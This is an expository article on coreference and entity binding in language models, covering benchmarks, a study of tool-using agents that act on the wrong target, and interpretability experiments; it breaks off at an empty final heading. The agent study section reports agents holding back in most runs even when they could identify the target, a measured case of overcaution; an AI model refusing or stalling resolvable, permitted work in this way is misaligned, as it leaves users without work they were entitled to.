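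By 2026, further training had come to make a large difference to how well language models did this task. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports that a combination of seven specialized models won with an average score of 77.11 over 27 datasets. The best entry in the language-model track scored 74.32, using a version of Google's open Gemma 3 that its team had trained further on the task. The gap between the two kinds of system had been 13 points a year earlier. The only team that relied on prompting alone used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and scored 46.19, below the organizers' baseline of 54.54.

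The Haiku entry's score depends partly on each dataset's conventions about what counts as a mention, and a few examples in a prompt can't convey them all. The score therefore doesn't show that Haiku misunderstands half of all pronouns. Porada describes an earlier study in which researchers checked language models' answers by hand and found many of them apparently right, even though the same models scored poorly on standard benchmarks. The Haiku entry also did badly on pronouns that speakers leave out, as they often do in Czech and Catalan.

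The competition's long documents are more informative for agents. Two of the teams built on the same size of Gemma 3 and finished within half a point of each other overall, but one scored 80.2 and the other 60.5 on excerpts from French novels. On Dutch novels, they scored 77.4 and 66.1. According to *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026), these documents are on average twice as long as the longest one in the previous year's competition. For just four datasets, including these two, the weaker team had switched to feeding its model the text through a sliding window. Novák and colleagues don't establish the cause, but the window is an obvious possible cause. In the French texts, that team's clusters also spanned about twice as many words as the true ones, as one would expect if the model kept reusing old entries for new characters.

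There is little evidence on conversation. The data in the 2026 collection closest to a team channel is a set of Czech spoken dialogues, on which the winning entry scored 76.7. In each dialogue, one person does most of the talking and the other adds short questions and comments. The annotators cut the transcripts every 50 sentences and marked no coreference across the cuts. Because the dialogues don't have three or more people writing in overlapping threads, they can't show how well a system would follow "he" from one thread to another in the invoice channel, let alone "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is speaking.

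### MRCR, a test of counting

Developers of long-context models often quote a test called multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR). In OpenAI's public version, as described in *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), researchers generate a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing, such as a formal letter about erasers or a riddle about cars. Several of the requests are identical. In the last message, the user tells the model to reproduce, for example, the sixth riddle about cars and put a given random string in front of it. A reply without the string scores zero. Otherwise, a standard program measures how closely the reply matches the right riddle.

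Scores have risen quickly. In 2025, the best of ten models that Mai and Attia tested scored 0.256 out of 1 on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a commentary from March 2026, compares models on a newer version of the test with eight identical requests. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts between 512,000 and a million tokens. All three makers have since released newer models. In LLM Stats' *MRCR 1M*, an undated table for a variant of about a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max has the top score, 0.835.

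These scores are comparable only for texts of the same length. LLM Stats' *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.930, well above its 76% at a million tokens, presumably because the texts were shorter. A model that copies out the wrong riddle may also get some credit for matching part of the right one, so the score is not a percentage of correct answers.

Despite its name, MRCR has little to do with coreference. To resolve a pronoun, a reader has to work out from meaning and context what the writer was referring to. The final request in MRCR states the kind of text, the topic and the number, so the model only has to find the matching items, count to the requested one and copy it. Mai and Attia classify MRCR as a retrieval test and call the task computationally simple. In a coreference version, the user would ask for "the riddle you wrote after I complained about the first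 one".

The test is relevant to one problem in the channel. If Dana has approved invoice 114, withdrawn the approval and approved it again, the channel contains two very similar messages, and only their order shows which one is "the second approval". A model with a poor MRCR score may well find the wrong one. But people seldom identify things by their order in normal conversation.

### Referring to things that don't exist

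A system also has to recognize when there is nothing to refer to. Karttunen's rules predict that "Michael didn't bake a cake" introduces no cake for later sentences to refer to. Schuster and Linzen tested whether the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 followed such rules, using sentences designed to differ as little as possible.

Their first experiment had 64 items. In a typical one, the context *C* is either "Michael baked a cake" or "Michael didn't bake a cake". One continuation, *R*, refers back to the cake ("and it was the best thing at the picnic"). The other, *N*, makes sense either way ("and it's not a big deal"). For each context they computed how much the model favored *R*:

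```
P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C))
```

A model passes an item if this ratio is higher for the sentence with a cake than for the one without. The test compares *R* with *N* because a model may assign a high probability to some third continuation after one context, which would lower the probability of *R* for reasons unrelated to cakes.

The models passed almost every item that involved "didn't", "wants to" or "failed to", while they did no better than chance on items that contrasted "I know that" with "I doubt that". But a model could pass the negation items without working out what exists, if it had only learned that negative sentences often come before phrases like "it's not a big deal".

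The second experiment blocked this shortcut by putting both kinds of phrase into one sentence, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". The model then had to prefer a continuation about the dog to one about the cat. Schuster and Linzen also swapped the nouns and the order of the clauses to make four versions of each sentence. People chose correctly almost every time. The models mostly beat chance on the main items but were much less reliable, and they got all four versions right for only a few items. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same noun in all four versions 52.3% of the time, regardless of how the sentence used it, and GPT-3 did so 7% of the time.

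Schuster and Linzen then let the two largest models write their own continuations. More than a fifth of each model's continuations referred to something whose existence the sentence had denied or left in doubt. After a sentence in which Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 continued, "The bag is not stuffed."

These results support the prediction that models mistakenly keep negated content in force, but only for models from 2019 and 2020. The errors shrank as the models grew, so they are weak evidence of the size of the problem today. Zhu and Frank (2024) followed up with a test called LIEDER and found that newer models did respond to whether a sentence had introduced an entity. Those models fell short on novelty, the condition in Heim's theory that a second "a dog" needs a second card. Neither test covers the assistants of late 2026, but if this weakness persists,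 an assistant could treat two similar invoices as one.

### Right tool, wrong target

In all of these tests, a mistake leads at worst to a wrong answer, but *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studies agents that act on their reading of a phrase. An agent told to "email Alex about the launch" can choose the email tool, make a valid request and still send the message to the wrong Alex. An evaluation that checks only for the right tool and a valid request would count this as a success.

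They separate the two parts of the decision with a formula. For an action *a*, let *t(a)* be the tool the agent chose and *ê(a)* the entity it chose, and let *t\** and *e\** be the ones the user intended:

```
EntityBindingFailure(a) = 1   if t(a) = t* and ê(a) ≠ e*
                          0   otherwise
```

(Their "binding" joins a phrase to a record outside the model, such as an account or a calendar event. It is different from the internal link between a name and a fact.)

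The experiment had 60 tasks in email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Five models attempted each task under six methods, for 300 runs per method. The models were Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two from Amazon's Nova family. Under four methods, the agent had instructions to act at once, in some cases after narrowing the list of tools or looking up possible targets. Under the other two, it could ask or refrain from acting if the target was unclear.

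| Method | Finished correctly | Wrong target | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Show only tools similar to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Show only tools needed next | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Look up candidates, then act | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Act only if confident of the target | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Check targets and record the evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

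No run used the wrong tool under any method. Looking up candidates didn't change the overall rate, presumably because a list of people called Alex doesn't show which one the user meant.

To pass the confidence check, the best candidate must score above a minimum and beat the runner-up by a large enough margin. Suppose someone in the channel writes "Send Sam the corrected total", and the scores are 0.62 for Ortiz and 0.58 for Lee. A margin of 0.04 is too small to act on, so the assistant should ask whether the writer means the engineer or the supplier. In the experiment, however, the researchers prompted the model to compare the candidates instead of using a separate program to compute scores.

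Asking first greatly reduced the number of correct results. Acting directly produced 222 correct results and 78 wrong targets. The confidence check eliminated all 78 wrong targets but left only 95 correct results. The agent held back in 205 runs, but only 25 of these had requests that were impossible to resolve without the user. In the other 180, 60% of all runs, the agent could have worked out the target from the information it had. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but their measure covers only tasks in which a single candidate fits the request. It doesn't count questions about a name that two people share when the context shows which one the user meant.

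In practice, the user would answer the agent's question and the agent would carry on with the task it had held back. The experiment stopped after one step, so it doesn't show how many of these tasks would have ended well. Whether holding back is worthwhile depends on the action. Suresh Babu and Indukuri weight errors in deleting or sending more heavily than errors in reading, and suggest that an agent that is only reading could return several candidates. An agent about to pay a supplier would be justified in asking even if it were fairly sure.

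The 26% shouldn't be taken as a rate for agents in general, because the percentages for each type of task imply that 13 of the 60 tasks produced 65 of the 78 wrong targets. Nobody could resolve five of those tasks without asking. The other eight depended on time, and most were requests to move a launch event when a similar internal meeting was also in the calendar. All five models missed all eight, which is a reason to check the answer key for those tasks. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because the agents that guessed were instructed to guess. If allowed to ask, the same models might have caught some of the unclear cases on their own.

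The breakdown does allow a test of the prediction that errors rise when several entities fit one description. No method chose a wrong target when there was only one plausible candidate. When candidates shared a name, the methods that acted immediately were wrong in 20% of runs, but they made no errors on similar customer accounts, near-duplicate records or different versions of a document. The errors occurred where the request and the records didn't clearly distinguish the candidates, so having several candidates isn't enough on its own to cause errors. Two people named Sam with clearly different roles may cause fewer errors than two meetings with almost the same title.

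### From a coreference score to a wrong recipient

There are reasons to doubt that a model's score on coreference tests closely predicts how often the model writes to the wrong person.

One problem is that the CoNLL score averages over the whole text, and gives the mention that determines a message's recipient no more weight than any other. If the earlier passage also included eight other entities, with five mentions each, and the system got all of them right but still took the two Sams for one man, its score would rise from 68 to 96. The assistant would be just as likely as before to send Ortiz's message to Lee.

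The score can also miss the mention that matters, because CRAC's main ranking leaves out entities that a text mentions only once. A user who writes "email Alex about the launch" may well not have mentioned Alex before, and the possible matches are in the address book. Even perfect clusters wouldn't identify which contact to use. That requires linking the text to a record, which coreference benchmarks don't test.

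Finally, a standard coreference score gives no credit for noticing that a phrase is unclear. It encourages guessing, because a guess might be right, while leaving the mention out loses points. For an agent about to move money, it would be better to reward noticing that the phrase is unclear than to encourage a guess.

No one has tested this directly, since CRAC and the study of wrong targets used different models. A poor coreference score is still a fair warning if differences in annotation rules don't explain it, because an agent that loses track of who "he" is within a page is unlikely to pick the right man from a directory. A good score is much weaker evidence that the agent will pick correctly. Someone deciding whether to let an assistant pay invoices would learn more by testing it on a few dozen requests that involve the company's own duplicate names, and counting how often it pays the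 wrong party and how often it asks for clarification unnecessarily.

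## How a model links a fact to the right entity

Suppose someone pins two rules to the invoice channel: "Dana may approve payments. Sam may not." The model has to link each name to the right rule. Having both names and both rules somewhere in its vectors isn't enough, because "Sam may approve payments. Dana may not" contains the same names and rules. Psychologists call this the binding problem. A person who sees a red square and a blue circle also has to link each color to the right shape, since the same colors and shapes could make a blue square and a red circle.

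The model can't have learned Dana's rule in training, so the link between the rule and Dana must be in the vectors it computes while reading the channel. Researchers study this kind of link mainly by activation patching in open models.

### Tags shared by a name and a fact

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that a model links an entity to a fact by including the same internal tag, called a binding ID, in the vectors at the entity's name and at the fact. To answer a question about an entity, the model finds the fact whose tag matches the entity's.

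They worked mainly with LLaMA-30B, an older open model, and with short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to name the city each person lives in. Their hypothesis is that the tag is itself a vector, which the model adds to the vector for the word. For name *e* and country *a* in pair number *k*:

```
vector at the name    = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
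vector at the country = f_A(a) + b_A(k)
```

Here *f* depends only on the word and *b* only on the pair. If that is right, simple arithmetic can swap the tags without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two pairs' tags by averaging over 500 samples, so that the effects of particular words cancelled out. They added this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand", which should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. They also made the same swap for the names. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

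| Tags exchanged on | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing because a second exchange would be unlikely to have repaired the vectors if the first had merely damaged them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Tags that are too similar also cause errors. When Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs tags that were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between two people. Tags from one task often worked in another. For example, tags from a task about colored shapes gave 0.71 accuracy on a three-person version of the capitals task, where chance is 0.33. Tags from short biographies gave only 0.47, and the model used a different mechanism for one question-answering format.

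### Order as an address

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied what the tags contain in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They gave models lists of seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and asked what one box contained. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction arranged the boxes in the order the text mentioned them.

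Pushing the vector for Box Z along that direction changed the answer from "coffee" to the next item, "stone", and a second push changed it to "map". A third push made no difference, and a fourth changed it to "string", skipping "coat", the item in between. According to Dai and colleagues, the steps are uneven because each place in the order covers a range along the direction instead of a single point.

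Order is different from token position. Extra words at the start of the text move every box to a later token, but Box Z is still the first box. The value along the direction followed the order and had almost no correlation with token position. This fits another of Feng and Steinhardt's results. When they changed the position information so that the two names traded places, the answers barely changed, because the model had already put the order into the vectors.

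Dai and colleagues still found the order direction when they rewrote the text so that the objects were "scattered around" instead of in the boxes. Order therefore works more like an address than like the fact itself. On this account, if Dana is the first person a text mentions and an approval is the first thing, both could get the same number, whether or not the text says that she may grant an approval.

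Real conversations give more than one fact about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies this with longer texts that might give both the city where Jose was born and the city where he now lives. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two coordinates could be read from the vector at each fact, one for the entity and one for the relation, which together form a grid. Moving a vector along the relation coordinate made the model favor a different fact about the same person. For the assistant, "Dana, may approve" and "Dana, works in" would occupy neighboring cells in this grid.

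### From the question to the answer

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama-7B finds the answer in a similar list of boxes. They replaced the signal along one connection at a time and found four groups of attention heads that matter most. Attention heads are the separate attention operations that run side by side in each layer. If the list includes "the apple is in Box F" and the prompt ends with "Box F contains the", the steps are as follows.

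1. At the "F" in the list, *structure reader* heads collect information from the surrounding phrase.
2. At the "F" in the question, *position detector* heads attend to the earlier "F" and pick up its place in the list.
3. At the final "the", *position transmitter* heads bring in that place from the "F" in the question.
4. Also at the final "the", *value fetcher* heads use the place to attend to "apple" and make it the likely next word.

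The word "apple" stays at its own token until the last step, and the middle of the circuit mostly carries its position in the list. Prakash and colleagues checked this by copying signals from a run in which the answer was the third object into a second run in which it was the first. The model then named the third object in the second run's list, although the two lists shared no objects. About 70% of the position detectors and 71% of the position transmitters carried this information. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because those heads are named only for what they attend to.

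The whole circuit has 72 heads. With the output of every other head fixed at its average, Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the full model. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. Further training on arithmetic raised the full model's accuracy to 82%, and in the models trained this way, the original 72 heads alone reached 72% or 73%. The training had mostly strengthened a circuit that was already there. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B and similar results in Gemma-2-2B.

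### Lookbacks

Some of the same researchers then found a more general pattern, called a lookback, which is described in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). The model makes two copies of a piece of information, such as "second drink". One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the content that the model may need. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that content. Attention compares a query vector at the current token with key vectors at earlier tokens. When the pointer forms the query and the address forms the key, the two match, and attention copies the content to the current token.

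Storing a fact with an address suits a model that processes text from left to right, because the model can leave the search until a question comes. When it processes the statement about Dana's permission, it can't yet determine whether the next question will be about Dana, Sam or something else.

In the test stories, Bob fills one container with beer, and Carla then fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds. If the question is about Carla and the container she filled, a first lookback uses her place and the container's place in the order to find "second drink", and a second lookback turns "second drink" into "coffee".

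To check for this intermediate stage, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They ran the model on this story and copied the vector at the last token into the run on the original story. In Llama-3-70B, copying at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The vector evidently encoded "first drink", which was beer in the original story. From layer 56 on, copying the vector produced "tea", because by then the model had replaced the drink's position with the word itself.

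If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, the model uses a third lookback to bring what Bob did into its answer about Carla. The researchers couldn't determine exactly what this lookback retrieves because the experiments used only two characters. Each test used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how it succeeds, not how often. The researchers also report lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

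### Three mechanisms at once

Most of this evidence comes from short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 pairs on nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They found that the models combine three ways of finding an answer:

- The *positional* mechanism uses the pair's place in the list.
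- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question, such as "Tim", to find the pair that contains it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer word.

The model needs the direct pointer because attention at each token can't use later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" contains nothing about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose vector contains "tea".

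In normal text all three lead to the same word. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues again copied the last token's vector from one run into another, with lists like these:

| Place | Original list | Other list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The original question is what Tim loves, and the other question is what Ann loves. If the copied vector conveys "second place", the model should answer "jam". If it conveys "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it conveys a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

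Gemma-2-2B nearly always gave the positional answer near the start and end of a 20-item list, but only about 20% of the time in the middle. Its other answers followed the word or the pointer, or were items near the indicated place. The experiment deliberately set the mechanisms against each other, so the 20% measures how often the model followed position, not how often it was correct. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same U-shaped curve in that model.

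Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score of item *i* when position indicates item *i_P*, the word indicates *i_L* and the pointer indicates *i_R*:

```
score(i) = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²)     position: a bell curve around i_P
         + w_lex · [i = i_L]          word: one item only
         + w_ref · [i = i_R]          pointer: one item only
```

A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights of the word and the pointer vary along the list. The bell curve widens toward the middle, where position supports the neighboring items almost as much as the right one. The formula scored 0.95 for how well it matched Gemma-2-2B's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50).

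With 10,000 tokens of filler text between the pairs, the lexical mechanism weakened and position became nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

### One list, three mistakes

Imagine that the channel has a pinned list of 20 people and what each handles. It includes these lines:

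```
 9. Priya Nair handles catering.
10. Sam Ortiz handles hardware.
11. Mei Tan handles printing.
...
16. Sam Lee handles refunds for the supplier.
```

The correct answer to "What does Sam Ortiz handle?" is hardware. Each mechanism would tend to go wrong in its own way.

| Mechanism | What the model searches for | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Somewhere around line 10 | Catering or printing |
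| Lexical | The line with "Sam" | Refunds |
| Reflexive (for "Who handles hardware?") | The name "Sam" itself | Sam Lee |

The mechanisms can correct one another. Suppose, using invented scores, that position gives lines 9, 10 and 11 scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.0, and gives line 16 a score of 0. Line 10 is barely ahead, so a small disturbance could make line 9 or 11 win instead. If the word "Ortiz" adds 3 to line 10, it wins by 5.2 to 2.0. But if the model matches only on "Sam" and adds the 3 to line 16, the supplier's line, that line wins by 3.0 to 2.2.

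The patching tests give evidence of the positional mistake, because the answers clustered around the indicated place. The two mistakes over "Sam" are inferred, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a different name in every pair and so did not test people who share a name.

If this account is right, two of the earlier predictions need adjusting. One was that errors come mainly from entities that the same phrase could describe. Imprecise information about position is another source of error, and it grows with the length of the list even when every name is different. The other prediction was that recent parties displace distant ones. Position favors both the beginning and the end of a list, so the model is most likely to mix up the people in the middle.

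### Links a model stores but doesn't use

A model may still hold the right link when it answers wrongly. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 open models eight names, each paired with a task, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one name. They trained a probe to read the right task from the model's vectors. On questions that the models got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. When the researchers changed only the name in the question, the probe's reading changed with it, so it wasn't just picking the latest task.

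They also pushed the model's vectors toward the probe's reading, without telling the system the right answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average, but it also made 3% to 36% of the previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model. The method is less useful for a model that seldom fails. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98% of the questions correctly, which left too few errors to study.

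*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* provides similar evidence. Gong (2026) had 15 models compare each item in a sequence with the one a set number of places back. When a model missed a match, the relevant attention heads had usually attended to the right item, but the content of competing items had interfered with the decision.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that when Qwen3-32B reads a description of Alice and then one of Bob, its vectors for the tokens in Bob's description contain traits of both people, in largely separate directions. The model uses this copy of Alice's traits to work out who came after her, or whether the two descriptions conflict. It doesn't use the copy to answer "Who is tall?", even though a probe can read the answer from it.

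### How far the experiments reach

Even when a patch succeeds, the model may have another way to link the fact to the entity, and it may use different heads in other texts. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found with two entities failed to reproduce Llama-3.1-8B's behavior with more entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found for the first item in a list worked less and less well for items further down.

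Mechanisms also differ with training and between model families. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text relied mainly on position, which tends to fail on inputs longer than those in training, while a model also trained on images matched the content itself. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied how models track boxes that swap contents. They found the binding signal in both queries and keys in Gemma models, but mostly in keys in Llama models.

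The number of links a model can handle also varies. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a list can contain before recall falls halfway to chance. The median was 3 for models with older training recipes and 16 for models with newer ones. Capacity stayed between 3 and 6 pairs across the older Pythia family, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's maximum of 24. Among models of up to 3 billion parameters, capacity rose roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82. The recipe made no detectable difference in this group after accounting for size, but only three of the models used newer recipes.

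All of these interventions were on open models, the largest being Llama-3.1-405B, and most used short artificial texts. Outside researchers can't repeat them on closed commercial models, because they can't read or overwrite those models' vectors. They can only compare answers, as Bogdan and Lindsey did with this puzzle: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." The model is then asked what Bob prepares. The wording makes a model more likely to attach two links to the single word "food", one for Alice and one for Bob.

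GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the large open model Qwen3-235B all struggled with such sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them. The newer models may use the copy that Qwen3-32B leaves unused or solve the problem another way. We can't tell which from their answers alone.

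## Updating the record as things change and the text grows

In most binding experiments, the facts never change. If the apple is in Box F in the first sentence, it is still there at the end. When facts do change, a model also has to work out which ones still hold. After Dana withdraws her approval in the invoice channel, a model that correctly links "invoice 114" to "approved" retrieves something that is no longer true.

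### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test of how well models keep track of changes, which many later studies have reused. A short text describes the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 changes to them. Each change puts something into a box, takes something out or moves something to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains", and the answer is correct only if it lists everything in the box and nothing else.

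The table follows one of their simpler examples step by step.

| Sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | book | apple | brain | |
| Move the book into Box 2. | | apple, book | brain | |
| Put the bell into Box 4. | | apple, book | brain, bell | |
| Move the bell and the brain into Box 5. | | apple, book | | brain, bell |

The right answer for Box 2 is the apple and the book, which a reader can find only by combining the opening with a later move. For Box 4, the opening and the third sentence are both misleading because the last move empties the box.

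In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues reported that a probe could read about 75% of the states from a model's vectors in a task similar to Kim and Schuster's. Kim and Schuster reanalyzed those results and found that the container was either unchanged or empty in 87.6% of cases. In the remaining cases, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time. Their own task therefore has no instruction to empty a box, and they report accuracy separately for boxes with different numbers of changes.

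The models tested are now old. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. A version of GPT-3.5 did better than an informed guess, but after seven changes to a box, it listed the contents correctly in little more than a quarter of cases. The GPT-3.5 models, trained on a lot of code, all beat the GPT-3 models, trained mainly on text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later compared open models on the same task to test whether code was the reason. It is hard to continue a program correctly without knowing the current value of each variable, so training on code may give a model more practice at tracking changes.

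### Why long chains of changes are hard

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups. If someone swaps cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3, the ball ends up in position 3. If they make the same swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in position 2. When someone adds and removes coins, however, the order doesn't affect the total.

With *q₀* for the starting arrangement and *m₁, m₂, …* for the changes, the final arrangement is:

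```
q_T = m_T( … m_2( m_1( q_0 ) ) … )
```

A person works through nested changes one at a time, starting with the innermost. A transformer layer processes all the input tokens in parallel, and only the layers run in sequence. A longer text gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add layers.

There is a shortcut, which is to combine neighboring changes before applying them to anything:

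```
round 1:  (m1 m2)  (m3 m4)  (m5 m6)  (m7 m8)
round 2:  (m1 … m4)         (m5 … m8)
round 3:  (m1 … m8)
```

Eight swaps take three rounds, about a thousand take 10 and about a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but with enough swaps, a model with a fixed number of layers must run out of layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made part of this argument precise in 2023. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose internal numbers have limited precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using gates that count their inputs. Following arbitrary rearrangements of five items is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits get deeper as the input grows. If the two classes really are different, as complexity theorists generally believe,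 no such transformer can follow chains of every length. (With four items or fewer, this obstacle disappears.)

Besides that conjecture, the result assumes that the model has to answer in one pass, that its precision can grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, and that it must be right for every possible chain. The result doesn't set a limit at any particular length. A model with 80 layers could do the 20 rounds that a million swaps require if each round takes only a few layers and training has taught the model to combine changes this way.

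In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, so the assumption of a single pass no longer holds. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, it can read that note at the next step. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, so the number of sequential steps grows with the amount the model writes. According to Tang and colleagues, several theoretical studies have found that this eases the limit on layers. However, the model may need to write a separate note for every swap.

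The limit applies only to some kinds of change. To find out whether invoice 114 is approved, a reader needs only Dana's latest decision about it, however many times she has changed her mind. In principle, attention can find that message directly. The box task is often just as easy, because most of its sentences name the object that moves. It gets harder with an instruction such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which can't be interpreted without knowing what Box 1 holds at that moment. When Kim and Schuster added such instructions, GPT-3.5's accuracy quickly fell toward chance as the changes accumulated. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) describes a version of the task that should be harder for a standard transformer, with this kind of instruction throughout and 32 changes in each text.

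### Gathering the facts when a question comes

The theory concerns what transformers could do at best. Tang and colleagues studied whether trained models actually keep a running record of every box as they read the box task. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and partly with Llama-3.1-70B, two older open models.

The researchers trained two sets of probes on the vector at the last token before the answer. For each of 100 objects, a global probe predicted which box the object was in, if any. A local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box the question was about. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 on objects the text had mentioned, where chance is about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5. The two scores are on different scales, but if the model had a full record at that point, both sets of probes should have scored well.

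The vector contained information about which objects the text had mentioned, though not sorted by box. Tang and colleagues also looked for a partial record at the sentences describing each change but found none.

The model seems to wait until it knows which box it has to describe, then gather the relevant facts in parallel. If it worked through the relevant changes in order, one layer after another, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Instead, the probes read them best in about the same layers as the final contents, though less accurately.

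Linear probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so these results don't rule out every kind of running record. Models can also learn to combine changes over successive layers, as Belinda Li and colleagues found in 2025 with models trained specifically on permutations. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is less necessary in the box task because its sentences name the objects.

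### Removal as a tag on the object

Gathering facts late makes removals harder to handle. If the text puts a jar in Box 2 and later removes it, both sentences are still in the text when the question comes, so the model needs a way to rule out "jar" as an answer.

Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for "jar" with and without the removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text. The removed object's score rose much less, so it fell behind the others. This also happened, more weakly, when the question was about a box other than the one in the removal sentence.

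They then trained probes to recognize whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it, or had never been there. The probes could detect this at two places in the removal sentence, the word "jar" and the box number. To find out which signal the model used, the researchers erased each in turn. Erasing the signal at the box number made no difference, but erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar again.

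So the tag that affects the answer marks the jar as removed without specifying the box. This works in the original task because no object is ever in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would fail and wrote 300 texts for each. The percentages in the table show how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
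|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't contain the object | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| The same kind of object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| An object that comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

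The larger model did better throughout, and it almost never lost an object that came back. It must therefore take some account of which sentence came later, although it still made many errors in the other two situations. Some of the errors with the hat, though not those with the two pills, may reflect a reasonable reading. A person told to remove a hat from an empty box might assume that the speaker had named the wrong box, which is the kind of accommodation that Lewis described.

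Erasing the tag in a single layer repaired between 59% and 74% of the failures with the hat and the pills, which supports the explanation. It repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's failures with returning objects, where the model also has to get the order of events right. (Llama's rate there was 50%, but from only a handful of failures.)

The tag at the box number would have been better to use, but it fades as the text gets longer, while the tag at the object's name stays fairly stable. Tang and colleagues suggest this partly explains why chain-of-thought helps. A model that writes down the current state as it goes has to carry each tag over only a short stretch of text.

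### What happens to a withdrawn approval

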